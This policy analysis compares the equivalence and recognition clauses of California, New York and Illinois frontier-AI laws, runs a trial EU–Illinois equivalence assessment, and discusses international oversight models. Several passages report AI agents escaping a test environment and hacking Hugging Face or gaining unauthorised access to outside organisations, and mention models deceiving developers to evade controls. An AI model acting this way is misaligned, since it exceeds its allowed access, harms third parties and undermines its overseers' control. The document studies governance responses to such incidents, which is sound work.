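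Illinois sets the most demanding conditions. Under SB 315 as enacted, the federal document must be intended to address catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent" to the state's act, so a shared purpose isn't enough. The document must also require large developers to undergo independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

The audit condition requires federal audits to cover both a developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. On a literal reading, Illinois doesn't expressly require its own auditors to check incident reporting. They check compliance with section 10 of the act, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. They would look at incidents indirectly, because section 10 requires a framework that describes how the developer identifies and responds to them. This difference would count against the test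 by the standard in IOSCO's account of financial assessments, where regulators said they chose outcomes that they could achieve at home.

Illinois also offers developers more for meeting these conditions. It treats a developer that follows the federal document as complying with "this Act", while California and New York excuse it only from their reporting rules. The Illinois act also protects whistleblowers and requires a registration fee, and it would be strange if a federal document on reporting, risk and audits excused developers from those provisions. Morrison Foerster read the clause more narrowly, as covering only the "corresponding requirements" of the act. That reading is more sensible and has some support in the words "to the extent that", but the legislators could have written the clause much more clearly.

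The Illinois agency "shall designate" one or more federal documents that meet all the conditions, but the act sets no deadline and doesn't address what happens if none exists. Presumably the agency has to wait until one does. If a designated document later stops qualifying, the agency must issue updated guidance on its website, but the act doesn't state that this ends the developer's protection. In California and New York, revocation expressly ends it.

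### Has any state used its clause?

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither state's clause is in operation yet. California has been able to designate a federal document since January 2026, but neither Cooley's March 2026 guide nor Morrison Foerster's July guide mentions a designation. One later in the year is possible, but California would have had few documents to choose from. Faveri and colleagues found no federal law that applied to large language models as of October 2025.

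Illinois's clause may be useful even if the agency never designates anything, because it shows Congress what the state would accept. The backers of SB 315 have openly used it to promote national policy, according to the law firm Akerman. Its sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, acknowledged that federal action would be preferable. Drafters of a federal bill who want developers to have only one set of duties now know that Illinois expects independent audits.

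But Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws without a state's approval, and Cooley reported in March that the White House was urging it to do so. Federal rules would then replace the state's even if they were weaker, whereas under the equivalence clauses a state agency judges whether the federal rules are good enough.

### Standards under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories called it "morally binding", and it leaves room for later federal legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal,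 2026).

The accord itself set no dates. In December the White House published five commitments with deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- by December 31, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a roadmap for technical safety controls
- by January 31, 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

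The January standards would probably not qualify under the state clauses. The clauses accept federal guidance documents, even non-binding ones, but the commitment is for each company to have internal standards, which are not a federal law, regulation or guidance document. None of the three laws defines "guidance document", so a state could argue that the accord itself or the White House statement counts. The state would then need to find a standard for reporting critical safety incidents, and none of the five commitments covers reporting incidents to anyone outside the company.

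The accord does better on the condition about purpose, because a plan to monitor model safety and install technical controls is plausibly meant to reduce catastrophic risk. That may be enough for California and New York. Illinois would also have to examine the audits, and a requirement to hire an auditor by a certain date falls well short of its own rules. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Illinois requires an audit every year, forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and requires the developer to publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

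A federal agency could solve the problem for California and New York by publishing short guidance that calls on frontier developers to report the same kinds of incident within 72 hours, with the clock starting at the same point as New York's. Both states could then designate the guidance. If they did, it would remain voluntary at the federal level, but it would be legally enforceable in both states against any developer that had declared its intent to rely on it. Developers might prefer to keep their commitment voluntary and file separate state reports, which are short.

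Crowell & Moring mention another candidate, an executive order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models. It has an advantage over company standards because the federal government issued it, but it too would need suitable reporting standards. The order also leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute brings a model into the regime. If the director chose a threshold above the states' 10^26 operations, developers of models between the two thresholds would have no federal standard to follow and would still have to report to the states.

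### Rules from other countries and other states

All three clauses apply only to federal documents. A developer in Paris whose model is available in California would still have to report to California even if it had sent the EU's AI Office a faster and fuller report than California requires. Likewise, a developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours must report it again to California, although the two states define the incident identically and New York's deadline is much shorter. An equivalence assessment between the two states would be easy, but the clauses give no agency the power to make one.

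The states are more flexible about paperwork. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and all three states let them include it in a larger document, such as a model card (a developer's public description of a model). One card could therefore serve several governments if it contained everything each of them required. Illinois complicates this slightly by requiring large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. But reusing a document this way isn't recognition of another regime, because the developer must still meet each state's requirements.

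International standards can also influence which models and developers California's frontier AI law covers. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide this, considering similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a federal definition where this is consistent with the law's purposes, but it isn't required to consider foreign laws. Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, foreign assessors may qualify to carry out assessments, but they must still apply EU requirements.

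One American bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, does accept foreign rules. It has almost the same name as SB 315 but a different purpose. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, it would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

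Under SB 3444, no agency would assess the EU requirements, because the legislature would already have accepted them by name. This gives developers certainty, but the bill contains no procedure for withdrawing the recognition if the EU weakened its requirements. A developer would also qualify by agreeing to be bound, and the provision doesn't make its protection depend on keeping that agreement. California's law, by contrast, protects a developer only to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

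SB 3444 also gives developers the same protection from liability if, instead of following the EU requirements, they agree to let a federal agency test their models. The two routes are hard to compare because the EU requirements give developers duties to manage risk, while the agreement gives the government access to their models. The bill doesn't require a model to do well in the tests.

California could extend its clause to other countries by adding "or foreign" after "federal", but it would then need a fuller assessment than the present conditions require. If a developer broke a designated EU rule, California's Attorney General would have to persuade a state court of what EU law meant. In the ANZ case, Pham said the CFTC was not qualified to make that kind of judgement about Australian law. The state would also need to know how the AI Office handles the reports it receives. New York's copying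 rule would be especially useful, because the developer could send its report to both governments even if confidentiality rules prevented the AI Office from sharing it.

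## A trial assessment of the EU and Illinois frontier AI rules

No authority has assessed whether the EU's frontier AI rules and Illinois's are equivalent, and Illinois law lets its agency recognise only federal documents. The following assessment is therefore only an illustration. It borrows the phrase "substantially equivalent" from the Illinois clause and applies it in both directions, using five outcomes:

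- the rules cover the dangerous models
- developers assess severe risks before release and during internal use
- safeguards match the risk
- authorities learn of serious incidents in time to act
- someone independent checks

There are three possible verdicts. "Met" means the assessed regime secures the outcome about as well as the assessing authority's own regime. "Partly met" means its text leaves an identifiable gap. "Cannot be judged" means the text looks good enough, but nobody has the evidence to say whether it works. Some of the verdicts could change if an outcome were stated more broadly or narrowly, as with the security of model weights.

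### What counts as the EU's rules

The EU AI Act describes the duties of providers of the most advanced models only briefly. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, according to a comparison of the EU and state laws by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

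The CFTC refused to let swap dealers rely on EU rules that they followed voluntarily. If Illinois took the same view of the Code, it could assess only the Act's brief duties, and most of the verdicts below would be worse for the EU. But signatories use the Code to meet binding duties, so it is reasonable to count it for those companies. Even for them, under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

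The two regimes are also at different stages. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties since 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later. An assessor in December 2026 therefore has only four months of EU enforcement to examine, because the Illinois law is not yet in effect.

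### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Illinois sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the EU's threshold but only 30% of Illinois's, and releases it in the EU and Illinois. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic risk, unless the AI Office agrees to exempt the model. In Illinois, it has no duties for this model. Its revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Even if the company had also trained a model above that threshold, Illinois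 would only encourage it to report incidents involving the smaller one.

The model could still come under Illinois law later. The state counts the computing power a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, so the company would cross the threshold if it improved the model with just over 7 × 10^25 further operations.

Neither threshold directly measures how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, a developer can build a more capable model with the same computing power, so a new model at 3 × 10^25 could be more dangerous than an older one above 10^26. The EU can adjust for this because the AI Office may also designate a model below the threshold. Illinois legislators wrote their threshold into the statute and gave no agency the power to change it.

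A low threshold can cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to consider updating the threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the gap in this example would disappear without any change to Illinois's rules.

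For Illinois, the coverage test is **met**, because every model above its threshold of 10^26 is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The state would only have to exclude models that the AI Office had exempted or that the developer had not put on the EU market. For the EU, the test is **partly met**. Illinois law doesn't cover models between the two thresholds. Above 10^26, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about a new model and report incidents, whereas the EU would also expect it to assess and reduce the risks. This second gap is narrower than the first because the Code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply.

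### Assessing risks before release and during internal use

A company that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It identifies the risks, works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must also run lighter tests at set points throughout the model's life.

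Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these samples to check some of the company's interpretation themselves, which they could not do with only a summary.

Illinois requires much less detail, but developers must publish it. Under the act's enrolled text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, in its transparency report for each new model. METR infer from this that the developer has to carry out the assessments, but the developer's own framework determines what they consist of. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028, but the provision on transparency reports has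 no such delay, so in 2027 developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state doesn't yet require. This should matter little in practice, since large developers already need a framework under California law.

Illinois law is clearer about models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" weakens this requirement, because a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send. From 2028, however, large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they assess and manage these risks.

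The Code covers development and internal use as well as release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have made this exclusion important. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that some lawyers argue the exclusion puts such testing beyond the Act's reach.

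The Commission is acting as though the Act may apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Until the Commission or a court settles the scope of the exclusion, Illinois can't be sure that EU law requires any assessment of a model a company uses only internally.

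The verdict is **partly met** in both directions. The EU's rules are stronger before release, while Illinois's apply more clearly to internal use.

### Safeguards that match the risk

The Code comes close to requiring this outcome directly. For the main risks, a signatory must define measurable levels of danger, based mostly on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risks are unacceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with them.

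Each signatory must name the attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. It may replace some of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective. This approach resembles the most useful version of the weight-security outcome discussed earlier. The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, though its reference to "other expected threat actors" could include them. It exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, which is sensible because a thief would gain little.

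Illinois requires a large developer to describe its safeguards and security practices in a framework and to follow it. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for either. A developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, even if it released a model that its own staff considered too dangerous.

The Code also lets the developer decide which risks are acceptable, so the regimes are closer than their wording suggests. The main difference is what officials can do if they disagree with the developer. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September 2026, when a journalist asked about the OpenAI incident, a spokesman raised the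 possibility of recalls. SB 315 gives Illinois officials no comparable powers.

The maximum fines also differ greatly. The EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Illinois's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, for a first violation in Illinois. The Illinois fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size, though a lawsuit could also hurt its reputation and fines for several violations could add up.

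From the EU's side, the verdict on safeguards is **partly met**, because the Illinois text contains no duty to hold back a dangerous model. From Illinois's side, the verdict is **cannot be judged**. The EU's written requirements are at least as demanding as Illinois's, but nobody can say how much the safeguards that developers adopt under them reduce the chance of a catastrophe. An assessor can therefore sometimes justify refusing recognition from the text alone, but cannot justify granting it that way.

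### Learning of incidents in time

The Code sets a different deadline for each kind of harm, while Illinois has a general deadline of 72 hours and a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. The Illinois deadlines look stricter but apply to fewer incidents. The table applies both sets of rules to invented cases, using METR's summary of the Code's deadlines.

| Incident | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
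|---|---|---|
| **A model disrupts a power grid, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries** | 2 days | No report required |
| **Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt** | 5 days | No report required |
| **A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies** | 10 days | 72 hours |
| **A reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death** | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

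The power-grid case falls outside Illinois's rules because the damage is below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. It would be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

If SB 315 had been in force in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had no duty to report the Hugging Face hack. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but the dispute over research and testing makes it uncertain whether that deadline applied.

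Accounts differ on how the Commission learned of the incident. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. The two accounts are compatible if officials knew and members of parliament did not. An assessor would also need to know how soon after discovering the incidents the companies contacted the Commission, and neither account includes this.

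After the first report, the Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Illinois allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its report. The first report matters most if officials have to warn a hospital or shut down a service, while later reports help them prevent a similar incident.

This outcome is also **partly met** in both directions. Illinois would object that EU officials might learn of a death a week later than Illinois officials would, while the EU would object that Illinois officials might never learn that a model's weights had been stolen.

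### Independent checks

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits that check whether a large developer has met the state's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, but it can impose security rules on the auditor, such as a ban on copying documents.

METR describes this as a procedural audit, meaning the auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised, not whether its models are safe. A developer with poor tests could pass if it ran them as its framework described. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so they may not see all the evidence behind its conclusions.

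Under the Code, signatories should have external evaluators test each new frontier model, and retest their most capable models at least every six months. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, a company can skip external evaluation if a comparable model has already proved safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become common if many developers compete for a few qualified evaluators.

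Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office's own power to have models evaluated extends to their source code. The office may have too few staff to use that power often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit.

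Early evidence suggests that the AI Office is using its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining those powers, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office doesn't appear to have fined any provider under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, so the absence of fines and withdrawal orders doesn't necessarily indicate weakness.

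External evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, while procedural auditors check whether a company followed its own release policy, so each could miss a problem the other would find. From the EU's side, the verdict is **partly met**, because Illinois doesn't require independent testing of models. From Illinois's side, the verdict is **cannot be judged**. External tests and an active AI Office could plausibly provide as much protection as a yearly audit, but this depends on how thorough the tests are and how often the office examines models, and four months is too short to tell.

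### What conditions could fix

An assessing authority could close many of the gaps by attaching conditions, as the CFTC did for EU swap dealers.

| Outcome | Illinois assessing the EU | EU assessing Illinois | Conditions that could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The rules cover the dangerous models** | Met | Partly met | The EU recognises Illinois's rules only for models above 10^26 from large developers |
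| **Developers assess severe risks** | Partly met | Partly met | Developers keep sending Illinois their summaries on internal use, and the AI Office their full reports before release |
| **Safeguards match the risk** | Cannot be judged | Partly met | The EU keeps its power to restrict or recall a model, but no condition would show that safeguards work |
| **Authorities learn of incidents in time** | Partly met | Partly met | Developers report to both authorities, using the broader definition and the earlier deadline |
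| **Someone independent checks** | Cannot be judged | Partly met | Illinois keeps its yearly audit, and the EU keeps its external evaluations |

Illinois can't yet judge whether the EU's checks are as good as an audit. It wouldn't need to under the condition on audits, because developers would still have to hire an auditor.

But under these conditions, developers would still have to follow most of both sets of rules. A developer that relied on EU rules in Illinois would still need the audits, incident reports and summaries about internal use that Illinois requires. It would mainly save the work of preparing a framework and transparency reports for Illinois, and it already has to publish similar documents for California. For a developer that relied on Illinois rules in the EU, the EU's conditions would come close to applying the Code. The CFTC's conditions for swap dealers were much less burdensome.

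On this evidence, neither authority should recognise the other's whole regime. The EU would have to refuse even under a fairly lenient test, because Illinois has no rule against releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. Illinois has a better case for recognising part of the EU regime, since the EU's requirements for assessment before release are clearly stronger than its own. It could accept the risk assessment in a developer's EU report as meeting its requirement, provided the developer published a summary. Without a summary, Illinois residents would lose information that state law now gives them, because the EU report is confidential.

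Incident reporting would be the easiest duty to combine. A developer could send one form to the EU and Illinois authorities at the same time, much as New York will require copies of federal reports. For example, the developer would report stolen weights to both authorities within five days, even if nobody was hurt, and a death from loss of control within 72 hours. Each authority would learn of some incidents earlier than under its own rules, and of others it would otherwise miss.

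### What more time would settle

Some of the missing evidence will be available within a few years. Illinois must publish its first yearly report on incidents by January 1, 2029, and the first audits should be available around then. By that time the AI Office will have had more than two years to test models and order changes. Illinois could ask how many models the office had examined, what it found and whether developers fixed the problems. It might then be able to judge the EU's independent checks.

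Waiting will help much less in judging whether safeguards match the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year under one regime and 1% under another. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then 82% under the first and 90% under the second. A decade without one would be likely under either regime, so it would barely help an assessor tell them apart, even though the first is twice as dangerous.

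The authorities could measure something easier to observe, such as how long a skilled team needs to get past a model's safeguards. If teams needed an hour under one regime and a month under the other, that would be a good reason to prefer the second. But researchers have no accepted way to convert those times into a probability of catastrophe, so the authorities still couldn't say how much safer the second regime was.

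## Could assessments replace common units in an international AI agreement?

The trial assessment could compare Illinois's and the EU's deadlines for reporting incidents, but it could not determine whose safeguards did more to prevent a catastrophe. Governments negotiating an international AI agreement would face the same problem with many more regimes. They could state their commitments in a common unit, such as training compute, though compute is a poor measure of protection. Or they could agree on a list of outcomes, let each country pursue them in its own way, and use assessments to find out which countries had achieved them.

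### The case for assessments

Suppose one country licenses AI developers, another makes them pay for any damage their models cause, and a third stations government inspectors in their offices. A treaty that required licences would force two of them to rewrite their laws, perhaps without making anyone safer. All three could keep their methods if the treaty specified outcomes instead. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an international organisation certify countries' AI regulation, and they defend this kind of flexibility as practical and respectful of national sovereignty.

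Assessments can also cover enforcement. A government could truthfully report that its law applies to every model above 10^26 operations even if its regulator had never inspected one. An assessor who asked for inspection records would find this out, provided the government shared them.

Outcomes also go out of date more slowly than units. In 2023 Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 operations as an example threshold for licensing models. The EU's threshold is ten times higher, and Illinois's is a hundred times higher. Trager and colleagues expected governments to keep adjusting the number as algorithms became more efficient. An outcome such as "developers test for dangerous capabilities before release" does not need that adjustment.

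*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) makes a similar argument about certificates for AI systems and organisations. It argues that certifiers should emphasise criteria that will stay useful and update the technical ones as the technology changes. Its example of a lasting criterion is ethics training for developers, which also illustrates the drawback of such criteria. Ethics training will probably still make sense in ten years, but an assessor can learn very little about whether a company's model is safe from the fact that its staff have had the training.

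### Comparing outcomes without a common unit

A critic could object that assessments still depend on a common unit but leave it unstated. An assessor who finds one regime as protective as another must have some scale of protection in mind, and the parties would do better to agree on that scale openly.

Whether an international AI agreement needs a common unit depends on its purpose. Climate negotiators need a unit they can add up because warming depends on the world's total emissions. An AI agreement that capped the world's total training compute would need one too. But if the parties only want every country to meet a minimum standard, an assessor has to determine whether each country's rules meet it, and can often do so without measuring how far above or below it they are. In *Cassis de Dijon*, for example, the judges could tell that a label would inform buyers without measuring how well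 informed German drinkers were.

Assessors still need to be able to tell whether a country's rules meet the threshold. Financial regulators could do this partly because they already shared standards on capital and had long records of losses. AI regulators have much less to work with, so the objection is partly right. Governments can do without a common unit of protection, but they need some shared evidence, such as results from the same test on the same model or incident records that use the same definition.

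### Harm from abroad or before release

An authority that withholds recognition keeps foreign firms out of its market. This works reasonably well for liqueurs, where the only risk is that buyers will be misled. It works less well for AI, because criminals could use a model to attack a hospital in a country where the developer sells nothing. A model can also cause harm without being sold anywhere, as when an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

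Suppose 20 countries host AI developers. In 19 of them, the chance of a disaster with worldwide effects is 0.1% a year, and in the other it is 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6.8% a year.

| Change | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| **None** | 6.8% |
| **The 19 safer countries halve their own risk** | 5.9% |
| **The 19 refuse to recognise the riskiest regime, which carries on as before** | 6.8% |
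| **The riskiest country matches the others** | 2.0% |

Refusing recognition helps only if it makes the riskiest country change. Defenders of assessments argue that it often would, because developers want foreign customers. Trager and colleagues propose that certified countries add pressure by refusing to export advanced chips to uncertified ones. They cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

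This pressure would work best on a developer that hopes to sell abroad. It would have much less effect on a government project or a company that can rely on a large home market. It is also too slow to stop an escaped agent, which can do its damage in hours. An agreement would therefore have to directly oblige each government to supervise the models its developers use internally and to be able to stop them. Assessors could check whether a government was meeting that obligation, but their assessments could not replace it.

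### From 380 assessments to 20

If 20 countries each assessed the other 19, they would need 380 one-way assessments. A 21st country would add 40 more. A central body that assessed each country once would need only 20 assessments, or 21 after the new country joined.

The figure of 380 is a worst case, because most pairs don't matter. If only three of the 20 countries host frontier developers, 57 assessments are enough, since each of the three needs an assessment from every other country. Authorities can also share the work, as regulators in Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan did with a common questionnaire on margin rules. But even three assessments would be a lot for a small country with a handful of AI specialists, who would be reading the same laws as their colleagues in other countries.

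If a central body overlooks a serious problem, every country that relies on it makes the same mistake, whereas one of several separate assessors might have noticed. A sensible agreement would let members keep the right to make their own checks, as the EU did with American aircraft. Two international bodies already assess governments in roughly this way.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In a FATF mutual evaluation, a team drawn mostly from other countries' authorities reads a country's laws, visits its officials and banks, and drafts a report. FATF's members then discuss the report and make the final decision to adopt it.

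The report contains two sets of ratings. The "technical compliance" ratings show whether the country's laws and institutions meet each of the FATF's 40 recommendations. The effectiveness ratings cover 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate money laundering and deprive criminals of the proceeds. A country can therefore score well on technical compliance but poorly on effectiveness.

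The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" list, and it puts the worst on a "black" list. It can't fine anyone, but banks become warier of customers in a listed country. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This severe penalty also falls on people and businesses that had nothing to do with money laundering.

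The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to put them into effect. Governments apparently find it easier to pass a law for the evaluators than to change how their police and regulators work. It is also hard to show that the FATF's work has reduced money laundering, because nobody has a reliable figure for how much there is. AI assessors would have similar difficulty showing that an agreement had reduced the probability of a catastrophe, because they would have no reliable figure for that either.

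The United States shows how far a body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can influence a powerful member. In 2016, FATF evaluators gave the country the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. The evaluation probably helped produce the law, but it couldn't stop the government from abandoning most of it.

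For AI, the most useful part of the FATF's method is that it rates the text of a law and its supervision separately. The trial assessment had to use "cannot be judged" for regimes that looked good on paper. With two ratings, an authority could give credit for the text and leave the supervision rating blank until it had evidence, so that a good law would not be treated as proof of good supervision.

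### Audits of aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee airlines, airports and aircraft. Its auditors don't certify airlines. They look at eight elements of a country's oversight system. Trager and colleagues class five of these as regulation, including aviation law, and three as implementation, including licensing and resolving safety problems. Between audits, ICAO can require a government to answer questions about specific parts of its oversight.

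If ICAO suspects that a government can't properly oversee its airlines, it can announce a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO can't ground airlines itself, so other governments decide how to respond. Some have linked their own rules to ICAO's standards. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the requirements for issuing them meet those standards. The FAA runs its own assessments of foreign authorities and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States.

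Thailand's experience under both systems suggests that a central assessment doesn't replace national ones. ICAO publicly flagged Thailand's oversight in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country that December, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Thailand's rating until April 2025, more than seven years later.

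ICAO also helps countries pass its audits. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Similar help would matter for AI assessments, because many governments would fail them for lack of specialists rather than unwillingness.

The audits test whether an authority is generally capable, but a capable authority can still make a terrible mistake, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. An AI regulator could likewise have good laws, experienced staff and a clean audit, and still approve a model it had misunderstood.

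### Certifying countries for civilian AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that combines features of both bodies and of the International Maritime Organization. It would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. They suggest that the assessment also cover outcomes, as the FATF's effectiveness ratings do.

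In one version of the standards, each government would license frontier models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The data centres would have to account for the advanced chips they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. A country with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

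Certified countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Countries might have to adopt these bans to get certified themselves. This requirement is clever because sanctions often fail when each government would rather leave the cost to others, whereas these bans would apply unless a government made an effort to avoid them. Trager and colleagues admit that this could also make the system brittle, since other countries might drop the requirement if one important market left.

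The import ban looks harder to enforce than it did in 2023. Customs officers can stop a crate of uncertified chips, but they have nothing to find when a company downloads an open-weight model and uses it to write software. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones.

Secrecy is another difficulty, because an international inspector who saw how a leading developer trained its models might pass the method to a rival state. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspections to each developer's home government. That protects secrets, but the organisation would then depend on the home regulator's account of its own work, as the European Commission depends on American officials for evidence about surveillance.

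The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes them too, partly because governments often regulate them through unpublished rules, and outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Under the proposal, a certificate would cover a company's commercial models but could miss a more dangerous model it had built for an army.

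Three years on, no such organisation exists. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months of a global summit.

### Would the United States and China accept a verdict?

Large markets could easily use assessments to pressure small ones. The EU's treatment of Swiss stock exchanges shows the risk, and AI offers more leverage than share trading does. Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that users abruptly lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US decision in which Europe had no say. A government that depends on such models would hesitate to rate American regulation poorly.

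The United States and China could refuse to take part, since neither has much reason to let the other assess its rules. According to *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a policy brief from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, the two countries dominate frontier AI and both seek influence by setting standards.

But the United States and China have both accepted outside evaluation. The FATF published a full evaluation of the United States in 2016 and of China in 2019, and ICAO audits both. A verdict from a central body with assessors from many countries is easier to accept than one from a rival. Small countries also have a vote in such a body, which they lack when the United States or the EU decides alone.

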